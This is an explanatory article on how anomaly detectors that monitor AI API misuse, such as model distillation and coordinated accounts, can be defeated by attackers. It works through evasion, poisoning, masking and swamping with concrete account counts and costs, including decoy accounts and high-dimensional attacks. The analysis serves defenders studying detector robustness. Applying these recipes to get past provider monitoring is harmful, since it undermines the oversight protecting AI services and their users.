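# Adversarial robustness of anomaly detectors that monitor AI API misuse

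## How AI services flag anomalous use, and what an attacker can change

An anomaly detector is a program that scores records by how far they depart from a baseline of estimated normal behaviour and flags those that score above a threshold. Banks run such programs on card payments. Companies that sell access to AI models run them on traffic through their application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send text to a model and receive text back. These companies look for misuse such as adversarial distillation, the unauthorised, large-scale collection of a model's outputs to train another model. They also look for harmful projects split across many accounts so that no single account looks bad.

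A detector is adversarially robust to the extent that it keeps working when attackers try to defeat it. One weakness of anomaly detection is that attackers can influence what counts as normal, because the baseline comes from past traffic and anyone with an account can add to it. How much influence they have depends on their share of the traffic and on how the detector uses that traffic.

### What a provider can see

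The provider has the text of each prompt and reply, along with the request's time, size, account and IP address. It also has the account's payment method and whatever details the customer supplied at sign-up. The request metadata and account details can matter more than the text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it traced copying campaigns to particular laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators. In one campaign, shared payment methods and coordinated timing suggested that the accounts were linked.

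A provider often can't see who is using its models or everything they are doing. Many API customers are businesses whose own applications serve thousands of people through one account. When Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, tries to identify an abusive end user, it relies on user information that those businesses send with their calls. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, which covers a warning by US security agencies, reports that some people copying models go through third-party resellers that automatically jumble user metadata. A project can also use several companies' models at once, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, in which case each company sees only part of it.

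### One request through the pipeline

A request might tell the model to act as an expert data analyst and lay out its complete reasoning. Anthropic gives a similar prompt as an approximation of what it saw in copying campaigns, but many honest customers might send the same thing.

Software first turns the request into numbers, a step called feature extraction. Some of these numbers are counts, such as the length of the prompt or the number of requests from that account in the past hour. The software also converts the text into an embedding, a list of often several hundred or more numbers that represents its meaning. Prompts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, even if they share few words.

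The detector then compares these numbers with the baseline. For embeddings, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on what operators should log, proposes measuring the distance from a new request to clusters of past benign requests. For traffic, Google Cloud's Apigee uses a model that continuously retrains on error rates, volume, request size, latency and location. Google recommends giving it at least two weeks of a customer's past traffic, and preferably twelve. Apigee also applies fixed rules, one of which flags an IP address that accounts for a high proportion of the traffic in a five-minute window. It protects APIs of every kind, not AI models in particular.

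After scoring individual users, a service must decide which ones to flag as abusive. Microsoft (2024) describes two methods, flagging every user above a fixed threshold or flagging the N users with the highest scores. Under attack, a fixed threshold lets the number of alarms grow without limit. A top-N list caps the reviewers' work, but N high-scoring accounts can push an abuser with a lower score off the list.

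In the process that Microsoft describes for its OpenAI service, a language model may then review a sample of the flagged material, and authorised employees step in when the automated review does not reach a set level of confidence. To enforce its rules, Microsoft first emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. It may suspend customers who do neither, or whose abuse is severe or recurring. Some customers with highly confidential data are exempt from human review, and Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate for them.

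The data-analyst prompt would probably clear the first comparison and never reach a reviewer, because nothing about it is odd on its own. Anthropic found it odd that variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. To detect that pattern, a provider has to score units larger than a single request.

### Requests, conversations, accounts, groups

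The next larger unit a service can monitor is the conversation. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a user proposes a game about an AI without restrictions, then asks how a fictional thief would explain a database attack, then asks for the working script. They suggest giving each turn a safety score and watching for a sharp or sustained fall.

Frequency matters when services assess an account as a whole. Microsoft gives a higher abuse score to accounts with a larger volume of severe content or repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules). Zhang and colleagues add two subtler signs: request volumes that repeatedly approach the quota without exceeding it, and successive prompts that differ by only a word or so.

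Groups of accounts are the hardest to score because the provider must first work out which accounts belong together. It does this by looking for shared payment methods, related timing and similar content.

A detector's error rate at one level, such as requests, is a poor guide to its error rate at another, such as accounts. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests and its mistakes are independent. An honest customer who sends 300 requests in a month then has a 95% chance of at least one false flag. A provider that acted on single flags would act against nearly all its regular customers, so an account-level score has to accumulate evidence across requests. A stateful monitor does this by keeping evidence from earlier requests, sessions or accounts and using it to judge new ones.

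### Why providers also train classifiers on known harms

Much of providers' monitoring uses classifiers rather than anomaly detection. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and estimates the chance that a new text is harmful. It can stop a request for a known kind of abuse the first time anyone sends it, even if the account looks ordinary. It is weak against kinds of harm that nobody has labelled yet, and against harmful projects split into pieces that are each harmless.

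An anomaly detector measures only how far use is from normal, so it needs no labels and can detect new kinds of abuse. But it will also flag harmless use that is unusual, such as a start-up's launch day or a university course whose 300 students all begin the same assignment on Monday. And it will miss any abuse common enough to have become part of the baseline. Providers therefore combine anomaly detectors with classifiers. Microsoft's system uses the classifiers' results as an input when it scores usage patterns.

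*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's own traffic, gives some public figures on how classifiers err. A language model rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The study then grouped the conversations by topic and compared each cluster's average rating with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The disagreements ran in both directions. The classifiers often flagged résumé advice, programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Because the comparison treats one model's ratings as the truth, these figures measure disagreement more than error, though the Dungeons & Dragons flags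 were probably mistakes.

### Clio and coordinated accounts

Clio, the system behind that comparison, is the best-documented public example of a provider looking for patterns across conversations. A language model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Clio turns the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. A language model then writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

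For ordinary research, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts, to protect privacy. Safety investigations drop that rule, and authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. One investigation found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, spread over many accounts. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts together were an automated operation, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster was identifiable by the identical, complicated prompt structure of its sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues note that several of these operations varied their wording enough to get past simple text matching, but not enough to separate their embeddings.

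People, not a threshold, decide which of Clio's clusters look suspicious, so it is not strictly an anomaly detector. Its published cases also come from the consumer chat service, although Anthropic runs it on some of its API traffic too. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot find a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. They also note that a suspicious cluster can contain innocent users, so Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone.

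### Why most alarms are false

That caution is based on arithmetic. In an illustrative case, a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive. Its detector flags 90% of the abusive accounts (its recall) and 1% of the legitimate ones (its false positive rate).

The detector raises 90 true alarms, but it also falsely flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate accounts, which adds 9,999 false alarms. As a result, 0.9% of the 10,089 alarms are correct.

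The cause is the rarity of the abuse. Before any alarm, the odds that a given account is abusive are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false positive rate:

odds after an alarm = (0.90 / 0.01) × (1 / 9,999) = 90 / 9,999, or about 1 to 111

An alarm multiplies the odds that an account is abusive by 90, but the account is still almost certainly innocent. Better recall barely helps. A detector that caught all 100 abusers at the same false positive rate would be right in only 100 of 10,099 alarms. For half the alarms to be right at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one legitimate account in 11,000. A detector's design can improve these results only by changing its recall or false positive rate.

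The review stage exists partly because a second check makes alarms more reliable. If a second detector with the same two rates examined only the flagged accounts, and its errors were independent of the first one's, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half the alarms would be correct. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because both detectors may flag the same legitimate customer, such as a translation agency with unusual working hours and documents.

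Grouping accounts also reduces the number of false alarms. If the million accounts fell into 10,000 groups and all 100 abusers were in one of them, a 1% false positive rate on groups would produce about 100 false alarms, compared with about 10,000 at the same rate on individual accounts. Although the proportion of correct alarms would hardly change, a small team can investigate 100 cases but not 10,000.

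All of this assumes that nobody is trying to change the two rates.

### Four words for what goes wrong

In evasion, an attacker shapes their own requests to score as normal, without changing the detector. For example, if the service flags any account that sends more than 1,000 requests a day, an attacker who needs 9,000 can send 900 from each of ten accounts.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker sends traffic to change what the detector learns. Suppose a detector flags any account whose weekly volume is more than double its average over the previous four weeks. An account that grows by a fifth every week is never flagged, and after thirteen weeks it sends more than ten times its starting volume. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar drift in the language that reaches an AI application. An adversary gradually introduces slanted phrasing until malicious requests in that phrasing are more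 likely to pass as normal. They suggest comparing current traffic with a trusted reference sample that the adversary could not have influenced.

The other two terms describe what happens to the alarms. In masking, hostile records keep other hostile records from being flagged. For example, suppose 1,000 ordinary accounts send an average of 100 requests a day, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 50, and one abusive account sends 5,000. The detector flags any account more than three standard deviations above the average, and it calculates both figures from all the accounts, including the abusive one. The threshold is about 590, so the detector flags the abusive account. Adding ten hostile accounts that send 50,000 requests each would raise the average and, far more, the standard deviation, which would move the threshold to about 15,400. The detector would then flag the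 ten decoys but miss the account that sends 5,000.

In swamping, the reverse of masking, hostile records cause legitimate records to be flagged. In the earlier example of 1,000 ordinary accounts, the threshold is 250 and perhaps one honest customer exceeds it. If an attacker adds 2,000 accounts that each send exactly 100 requests a day, the average stays the same but the spread shrinks, and the threshold drops to about 187. If the ordinary accounts follow a bell curve, around 40 of them now exceed the threshold, though their behavior hasn't changed. Hostile accounts made up two-thirds of all accounts in the swamping example and about 1% in the masking example, but those proportions are specific to this crude detector.

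### Counting requests and counting accounts

The contamination fraction is the share of a baseline's underlying data that an attacker controls, and its value depends on what one counts.

In the example service, the 100 abusive accounts make up 0.01% of all accounts. A real campaign gives a rough guide to how many requests they might send. WDEZ, a local radio station's news site, reported Anthropic's claim that one copying operation peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. If each abusive account sends 850 requests a day and each legitimate account sends 10, the abusive accounts send 85,000 of the service's roughly 10 million daily requests. That is more than 0.8% of requests, about 84 times their share of accounts.

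An attacker can also hold a larger share of accounts than of requests. For example, one who opens 10,000 accounts and sends one request a day from each might hold about 1% of the accounts but 0.1% of the requests. Many low-volume accounts like these can distort a baseline that weights accounts equally, while a baseline that averages over requests is more exposed to a few busy accounts. A claim that a detector tolerates some percentage of hostile data therefore means little unless it specifies the unit, such as accounts or requests. This also applies to the detector's formal breakdown point, the smallest fraction of contaminated data at which an attacker can make it fail completely.

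### What limits the attacker

An attacker is limited first by the number of accounts it can hold. To control 1% of the accounts at the example service, it needs about 10,000 and must replace any that are banned. Some attackers can manage this. Anthropic reports that a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Sign-up checks make accounts more expensive to obtain, and Anthropic says it has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts used most often.

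Money is the second constraint. At an assumed five dollars per account, those 10,000 accounts cost $50,000 before sending any requests. Traffic also costs money, and decoy traffic only provides cover, whereas the requests in a copying campaign also yield training data. An attack that must supply 1% of a service's requests every day for twelve weeks may work mathematically but cost more than it is worth.

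Evasion also depends on how much the attacker knows about the detector. An attacker who knows the features and the threshold can stay just below the threshold, while one who doesn't has to guess and leave a margin. Google Cloud withholds the details of its anomaly model for this reason. This secrecy weakens over time, because attackers learn something about the threshold from every ban and every week without one. An attacker with thousands of cheap accounts can sacrifice many of them to find it.

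## How many bad records it takes to break a simple detector

The simplest detector uses one number per account, such as its requests per day. It estimates a centre and a spread from past traffic, subtracts the centre from each account's number, divides by the spread, and flags the account if the result is above 3 or below −3. The number of hostile accounts needed to defeat it depends mostly on which measures of centre and spread it uses.

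Simple detectors usually measure the center and spread of the data with the mean and standard deviation. The robust alternatives are the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the records from their median. Suppose five accounts send 80, 90, 100, 130 and 4,000 requests. The mean is 880 and the standard deviation is 1,560, so the busiest account is only 2.0 standard deviations above the mean and passes. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 30 and 3,900, so the MAD is 20. Detectors usually multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it equals the standard deviation on bell-curve data. The busiest account is then about 130 scaled MADs above the median.

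*Robust Statistics, Part 1* (Rousseeuw, 2019) gives a similar example. The classical rule, based on the mean and standard deviation, gives an outlier a score of 2.8 and misses it. With the median and a rescaled interquartile range instead, the same outlier scores 31.0.

### Breakdown points of the four estimates

The standard measure of this difference is the finite-sample breakdown point, which David Donoho and Peter Huber defined in 1983. Take n records and let an adversary replace k of them with any values at all. The breakdown point is the smallest share k/n at which the estimate can move without limit. In symbols close to those of Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*:

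breakdown point of T at x = (1/n) × the smallest k for which sup D(T(x), T(x′)) = ∞

x is the original sample, x′ is any sample that differs from it in at most k records, "sup" is the upper limit over all such samples, and D is the distance between two estimates. For a centre, D is the ordinary difference. For a spread, D is the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio, so a spread breaks down if it either grows without limit or shrinks to zero. Shrinking to zero matters because a detector divides by the spread.

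| Estimate | Breakdown point | Records needed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/n | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1/n | 1 |
| Median | ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n | 500 |
| MAD, if no two records are equal | ⌊n/2⌋/n | 500 |

Moving one record by a distance d moves the mean of n records by d/n, and nothing limits d. The same record can also inflate the standard deviation without limit. The median stays within the range of the honest values as long as they are the majority.

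Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, show how the median fails by taking 20 values from a standard bell curve and moving them, one at a time, about 200 units to the right. The median stays near zero through the first nine moves, then jumps to about 100 on the tenth.

Any reasonable estimate of a centre moves with the data when all the data shift by the same amount, and no such estimate can withstand corruption of half the records. Suppose an adversary moves half the records a distance d to the right. The data would be the same if that half were genuine and the adversary had moved the other half d to the left. The correct centres in these two cases are d apart, but the estimate is the same in both, so in at least one case its error must grow with d.

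Tied values can lower the MAD's breakdown point far below one half. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give a sample of 11 values of which five equal 1.3. Changing one other value to 1.3 puts more than half the sample at a single point, which drops the MAD to zero, so its breakdown point for this sample is 1/11.

Request counts are whole numbers, and many accounts may share the same small count. In a group of 1,000 honest accounts, 450 might send exactly one request a day and the rest more. If an attacker adds 101 accounts that also send one request a day, making up 9% of the new total, then 551 of the 1,101 accounts share that count. Because this is more than half, the median absolute deviation (MAD) is zero, and the detector flags every account that sends two or more requests.

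In that example the attacker adds records, whereas in Donoho and Huber's definition the attacker replaces existing ones. Adding is closer to what an API customer can do, since nobody outside the provider can delete other customers' traffic. It is also a slightly weaker attack. To move the median arbitrarily far, an attacker who can only add records must add as many as there are legitimate ones, so the bad records again make up half of the total.

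### From estimates to alarms

A shifted estimate matters to a provider only if it changes which accounts the detector flags. In *The identification of multiple outliers*, Davies and Gather (1993) extended the idea of breakdown to detection rules. They first defined an outlier by its position relative to the distribution of the good records, regardless of what process produced the outlier. For a chosen small probability α, the outlier region is the set of values far from the bulk of the distribution where a good record falls with probability α. For a normal distribution with α = 0.27%, the region is everything more than three standard deviations from the mean.

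A fixed α produces more false alarms as the sample grows. One remedy is to set α = 1 − (1 − a)^(1/N) for N records, so that the chance of at least one good record falling in the region is a. With a at 5%, the region starts 4.05 standard deviations from the mean for 1,000 records and about 5.4 for a million.

A detection rule only estimates this region, and hostile records can spoil the estimate in two ways. Schultze and Pawlitschko, in *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*, restate the two breakdown points with slight changes, for n good records and k added outliers:

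- The masking breakdown point is k/(n + k) for the smallest k at which the rule can miss an outlier that is arbitrarily far out.
- The swamping breakdown point is k/(n + k) for the smallest k at which the rule can treat a good record as an arbitrarily extreme outlier.

The definition of swamping is so strict that a rule can wrongly flag a tenth of all customers without breaking down, if it scores them as only mildly unusual. Schultze and Pawlitschko prove that even a stepwise test that uses the ordinary mean has a swamping breakdown point of at least one half. A provider would learn little from that figure about how many false alarms to expect.

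### Why the three-standard-deviation rule fails at 10%

Let a share p of the records sit at one point, a distance d above the centre of the rest, and measure d in units of the honest standard deviation. The mean moves up to pd, which leaves the hostile records (1 − p)d above it. The variance becomes (1 − p) + p(1 − p)d². Each hostile record therefore scores

(1 − p)d / √[(1 − p) + p(1 − p)d²]

As d grows, the first term under the root becomes negligible, d cancels, and the score approaches √[(1 − p)/p] from below. At p = 1% that ceiling is 9.95, so the rule catches the group if d is large enough. At p = 10% the ceiling is exactly 3, so the rule flags none of the hostile records, however far their volume is above normal.

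With a threshold of c standard deviations, an attacker needs a share of 1/(1 + c²) of the records to avoid detection. A higher threshold is therefore easier to defeat. The attacker needs 5.9% of the records at c = 4 but only 3.8% at c = 5. This is a problem for providers because rare abuse calls for a very low false positive rate, which requires a high threshold. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the rate had to be about 0.009%. On a bell curve, that requires a threshold of about 3.9, which a group making up 6.1% of the records could evade.

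An attacker who is willing to lose an account needs far fewer decoys. The earlier masking example used ten decoys to hide an account that sent 5,000 requests a day among 1,000 ordinary accounts. A single decoy that sends 60,000 requests a day would also hide it, because it raises the threshold from about 590 to about 5,900, and every account below the threshold passes. The detector catches the decoy, which scores more than 31. A more extreme decoy would hide a more extreme abuser, without limit, so two hostile accounts, one caught and one hidden, are enough for masking breakdown.

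An obvious defence is to remove the decoy and run the detector again. Statisticians call this inward testing. The detector tests the most extreme record, removes it if it is flagged, and repeats until a record passes. This works against the lone decoy because the second pass flags the account with 5,000 requests. It doesn't work against a large enough group of records at one point, because the first test flags nothing and the procedure stops.

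Schultze and Pawlitschko work this out for exponential data, a skewed distribution that statisticians often use to model lifetimes and waiting times. The classical test they study divides the largest value by the mean. When k of N records sit together very far out, that ratio approaches N/k, and the test misses them all once N/k is no larger than its critical value. With 1,000 records and a 5% chance of any false alarm, the critical value is about 9.9, so roughly 10% of the records are enough to defeat the test. With a million records, about 6% are enough, and the share falls towards zero as the sample grows. The three robust versions they study, one of which uses a rescaled median, have masking breakdown points of one half.

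Outward testing starts from a central core of records and works towards the extremes. According to Davies and Gather's 1993 paper, it can also reach the highest possible breakdown point. They still preferred rules that use robust estimates, because these did better in a closer analysis of the worst case, and they recommended one based on a suggestion by the statistician Frank Hampel. The median and MAD rule, often called the Hampel identifier, is of this kind.

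### Huber's contamination model and the harm below one half

Breakdown points describe only total failure. To find out how much damage a smaller share of hostile records does, one needs a model of the mixture. Huber supplied the usual one in 1964:

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

G is the distribution of ordinary records, H is any distribution the attacker chooses, and ε is the contamination fraction. The detector learns from F.

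John Tukey had already worked with contaminated distributions. Stigler (2010) recounts that, of the people Tukey quizzed, only the statistician R. A. Fisher foresaw how large an effect a small contamination could have. Hampel's (1992) *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* credits Huber with the first general mathematical definitions of an approximately valid model.

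In the model, the attacker can add records with any values but can't change the honest ones, which fits API traffic fairly well. It would not fit an insider who could edit the logs. With ε = 30%, an attacker who only adds very high records can raise the median by 0.57 standard deviations, while one who can replace the lowest 30% of honest records with very high ones can raise it by 0.84.

The bias of an estimate is how far the contamination moves it. If a share ε of the records is bad, the mean can be moved any distance, however small ε is, as long as it is above zero. For the median on bell-curve data, the worst case is an attack that places all the bad records on one side, such as the high end. The lower half of the mixture then consists entirely of honest records, so the median moves to the point below which a share 1/(2(1 − ε)) of the honest records lie.

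The MAD also grows, because some of the nearest half of the records have to come from further away. At ε = 30% the calculation runs as follows:

1. The median moves to the honest records' 71.4th percentile, 0.57 standard deviations above the true centre.
2. Half of all records is now 71.4% of the honest ones. To cover that many around the shifted median, the MAD has to be 1.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.67 on clean data.
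3. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives a spread of 1.84.
4. The upper threshold is 0.57 + 3 × 1.84, or about 6.1 standard deviations, compared with 3 before the attack.

An account 5 standard deviations above normal would have set off an alarm on clean data but now passes. Schultze and Pawlitschko compare rules that have the same breakdown point by their largest nonidentifiable outlier, which is the most extreme value a rule can miss when some of the data is bad. The effect also occurs on exponential data, where the same 30% of bad records raises the threshold of their median-based rule by a factor of about 1.8.

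An attacker can swamp the detector with false alarms by putting hostile records at the centre of the data. If hostile records make up 30% of the data and sit exactly at the median, the half of all records closest to the median includes only the nearest two-sevenths of the honest ones (20% of all records). These lie within 0.37 standard deviations of the median, so the rescaled spread falls to 0.54 and the threshold to 1.63. The detector then flags about 10% of honest records, counting both tails, compared with 0.27% on clean data.

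The same calculations for other shares give:

| Hostile share | Highest score of a distant group, mean and SD rule | Upper threshold of median and MAD rule, hostile records far out | False positive rate of median and MAD rule, hostile records at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 3.0 | 0.27% |
| 1% | 9.95 | 3.05 | 0.30% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.87% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.0% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 6.1 | 10% |
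| 40% | 1.2 | 9.6 | 35% |
| 49% | 1.0 | 20 | 91% |

When 49% of the records are bad, the median and MAD have not broken down, but a detector that uses them wrongly flags 91% of honest customers, which makes it useless. A breakdown point of one half therefore does not show whether the damage at 30% or 40% is tolerable.

At 1% contamination, though, the attack barely affects the robust rule. In the service with a million accounts, an attacker who added 10,000 more could raise the threshold from 3 to 3.05 or cause about 330 extra false alarms. Reaching 30% would take about 429,000 accounts, which would cost about $2.1 million at $5 each. Keeping separate baselines for small groups of customers weakens this protection, because 429 accounts are enough to make up 30% of a baseline that also contains 1,000 honest ones.

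Even those 429 accounts provide little masking. If the honest accounts average 100 requests a day with a standard deviation of 50, as before, the threshold rises from 250 to about 404, so each hidden account can send roughly 150 more requests a day. To hide the account that sends 5,000, the attacker would need about 1,000 decoys, compared with one under the classical rule.

The robust rule, which uses the median and MAD, is more vulnerable to swamping than the classical rule. With 30% of records at the centre, the classical threshold falls to 2.5 standard deviations and the false positive rate rises to 1.2%, while the robust rule's false positive rate rises to 10%. In the earlier swamping example, it took 2,000 hostile accounts to lower the classical threshold to 187 requests and get about 40 busy customers flagged. Under the robust rule, 429 accounts sending 100 requests each lower the threshold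 to about 181 and get about 50 busy customers flagged, along with a similar number of unusually quiet ones. These accounts also cost less to run than decoys because they send only ordinary volumes, and none of them looks unusual.

Davies and Gather's modified MAD prevents the simplest form of this attack. The ordinary MAD is the smallest distance around the median that covers half the records. The modified version must cover a share (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest share of records at any single value within that distance. If an attacker puts 30% of the records exactly at the centre, the distance must cover 65%. Subtracting the attacker's 30% leaves 35%, which is half of the legitimate 70%, so the estimate is the same as it would be without the attacker's records. The attacker can respond by spreading the records over several nearby values, which makes Δ small again.

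The false positive rates above also assume a bell curve, and request counts are probably much more skewed. On exponential data with no attacker, a median and MAD rule with a threshold of 3 flags 5.9% of records, and the classical rule flags 1.8%. A provider would have to transform the counts, such as by taking logarithms, or set the threshold to suit the distribution of its own data.

### Doubts about the breakdown point

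In their 2005 paper, Davies and Gather questioned how much the breakdown point explains. They argued that comparing breakdown points makes sense only among equivariant estimates. For an estimate of the centre, this means that adding 10 to every record adds 10 to the estimate. Without that restriction, a breakdown point of 1 is easy to reach. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (He, 2005) does so by cutting off any estimate at n and −n. The estimate can then no longer move without limit, so formally it never breaks down.

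A monitor could likewise cap its threshold at 10,000 requests a day. An attacker who pushed the threshold from 250 to that cap would have defeated the monitor, whatever its formal breakdown point. A tighter cap could still be sensible. Davies and Gather agree that prior knowledge of the possible range can justify an estimate that is not equivariant.

They also found the concept fragile among equivariant estimates. Suppose a sample has three values, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, plus a copy of all three shifted a long way off. Every equivariant estimate of the centre can break down on this sample, because nothing distinguishes the original from the copy. If the copy is made with 1.51 in place of 1.5, some equivariant estimates can pick out the original, though the median still breaks down. Equivariance alone therefore does not explain why the median fails when half the values are bad, and an attacker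 with half the accounts is sure to defeat every equivariant rule only if the hostile accounts reproduce the pattern of the honest ones.

Rousseeuw (2005), in a *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, was not convinced by the second argument. He replied that breakdown is a worst-case concept, so one bad sample is enough to prove the limit. The median's behaviour on the altered sample follows from other simple properties; for example, raising a record never lowers the median. This seems the better reading for security, since an attacker can look for the worst case.

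In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalled that his original definition of the breakdown point, in his 1968 thesis, did not involve equivariance. He had introduced the breakdown point to mark how far one could trust a straight-line approximation to the effect of small contamination. His rule of thumb is that the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

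The straight-line approximation puts the median's worst-case bias at 1.25ε standard deviations, which is 13% too low at ε = 12.5% and 27% too low at ε = 25%. A defender who used it would underestimate how far an attacker could shift the median, so the exact formula is safer.

Xuming He, who gave the example of the cut-off estimate, advised readers to follow the spirit of the definition rather than its letter. In his view, there is usually no good reason to aim for the highest possible breakdown point, because it has to be balanced against a procedure's other qualities. The MAD, for example, has the higher breakdown point but is easier to shrink, as the swamping figures above show.

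A further objection concerns data in which each value depends on the one before, as daily traffic usually does. Genton and Lucas (2005), in another *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, consider a model that predicts each value as a multiple of the previous one. A single enormous record drives the ordinary least-squares estimate of that multiple to zero. Zero is in the middle of the permitted range, so the estimate is not extreme, but it no longer carries information about the clean data. Genton and Lucas proposed defining breakdown as this loss of information. Under their definition, least median of squares, a robust method, tolerates 22.1% contamination in this model, although its breakdown point in simple regression is 50%.

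Davies and Gather rejected the proposal in their rejoinder. They argued that an insurer that always assumed a male life expectancy of 75 would not be ruined, even though its estimate contained no information. For them, the important measure is how far an estimate ends up from the value it should have. Where breakdown doesn't suit a problem, they suggest comparing the bias of different estimates directly, as the table above does for thresholds and false alarms.

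Tyler (2005), in a further *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, warned against reading the breakdown point as the proportion of bad data that a method can tolerate. His example is a family of estimates that ignore records far from the estimated centre, and in effect locate the densest part of the data. He simulated a sample with 80% of its values from a standard bell curve and 20% in a tight cluster around 5. With a narrow window, the estimate fell on the cluster, and moving the cluster further away would have moved the estimate too. However, bad records that are more spread out than the good ones can't break such an estimate, even when they are the majority.

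Automated accounts under one controller may well form a tight cluster of this kind. If so, they would be more dangerous than the same number of scattered accounts to a baseline that follows the densest traffic. But Tyler also points out that in some applications the analyst is looking for compact groups. Detecting coordinated misuse is one such application.

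## What changes when each request has hundreds of features

Monitors rarely score accounts on one number. They can combine request volume, timing and prompt length with an embedding, which adds several hundred features. Applying the one-feature rule to each feature separately works badly. If 1,024 features are independent and each rule wrongly flags 0.27% of honest records, at least one rule wrongly flags about 94% of honest records. Separate rules also miss records whose features are normal individually but unusual in combination.

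### Mahalanobis distance

The standard way to score all the features together is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a record is from the centre relative to the spread of the data in that direction. For a record x it is

D(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)]

Here m is the mean of the records and S is their covariance matrix, a table showing the variance of each feature and how much each pair of features rises and falls together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

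Suppose accounts that send more requests usually also send more words, with a correlation of 0.9. An account two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. An account two standard deviations above average on requests and two below on words has a distance of 8.9, because almost no honest account sends so many requests with so few words. A common cut-off for two features is 2.7, which 2.5% of normally distributed data exceed.

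### How a hostile group distorts the mean and covariance

The mean and covariance come from the same traffic that the detector scores, so hostile records can distort both. Rocke and Woodruff (1996), in *Identification of Outliers in Multivariate Data*, give the expected effect when a share e of the records belongs to a group that lies a displacement μ away from the honest centre m₀:

mean = m₀ + eμ

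covariance = (1 − e)S₀ + eΩ + e(1 − e)μμᵀ

S₀ is the covariance of the honest records, and Ω is the covariance of the hostile group. The last term stretches the covariance along the line from the honest centre to the hostile group. The detector measures distance relative to the spread, so this stretching makes the hostile group appear closer than it is.

If the hostile records all sit at one distant point, their distance can't exceed √[(1 − e)/e], the same ceiling as with one feature. But honest records score much higher, because each feature adds about 1 to their squared distance. With d features, an honest record's distance is about √d even when nobody is attacking. At e = 1%, the hostile ceiling is 9.95, but honest records with 1,024 features average about 32, so the hostile group appears far closer to the centre than the honest records do.

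Rocke and Woodruff prove that a distant point of this kind scores below the honest average once its share exceeds 1/(d + 1). For 1,024 features, that threshold is just under 0.1%. In a service with a million honest accounts, about 977 hostile ones would be enough, costing under $5,000 at five dollars each. Defeating the three-standard-deviation rule on one feature took about 111,000 hostile accounts.

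Identical records are easy to find in other ways, and Rocke and Woodruff's algorithm deletes exact duplicates before it starts. An attacker can avoid this by varying the hostile records as much as honest customers vary theirs. The hostile group's average score is still always higher than that of honest records, but with many features the gap is small. With 1,024 features, a very distant group that makes up 1% of the records has an average distance of 33.5, compared with 32.0 for honest records, and individual distances vary by about 0.7. At 10%, the averages are 32.1 and 32.0, which are too close to separate the two groups.

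### The 1/(d + 1) limit

One remedy is to give distant records less weight. M-estimates do this by computing every record's distance, reducing the weight of the far ones, recalculating the mean and covariance, and repeating these steps until the result settles. They are quick to compute even with many features. However, the statistician Ricardo Maronna found in 1976 that none of the M-estimates he studied had a breakdown point above 1/(d + 1) for d features, as Dümbgen and Tyler recount in *On the Breakdown Properties of Some Multivariate M-Functionals*.

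Dümbgen and Tyler work out exact breakdown points for smoothly distributed data. Tyler's earlier estimate of spread, which takes the centre as given, breaks down at 1/d. Estimates that fit a t-distribution (a bell-like curve with heavier tails) with ν degrees of freedom break down at 1/(d + ν).

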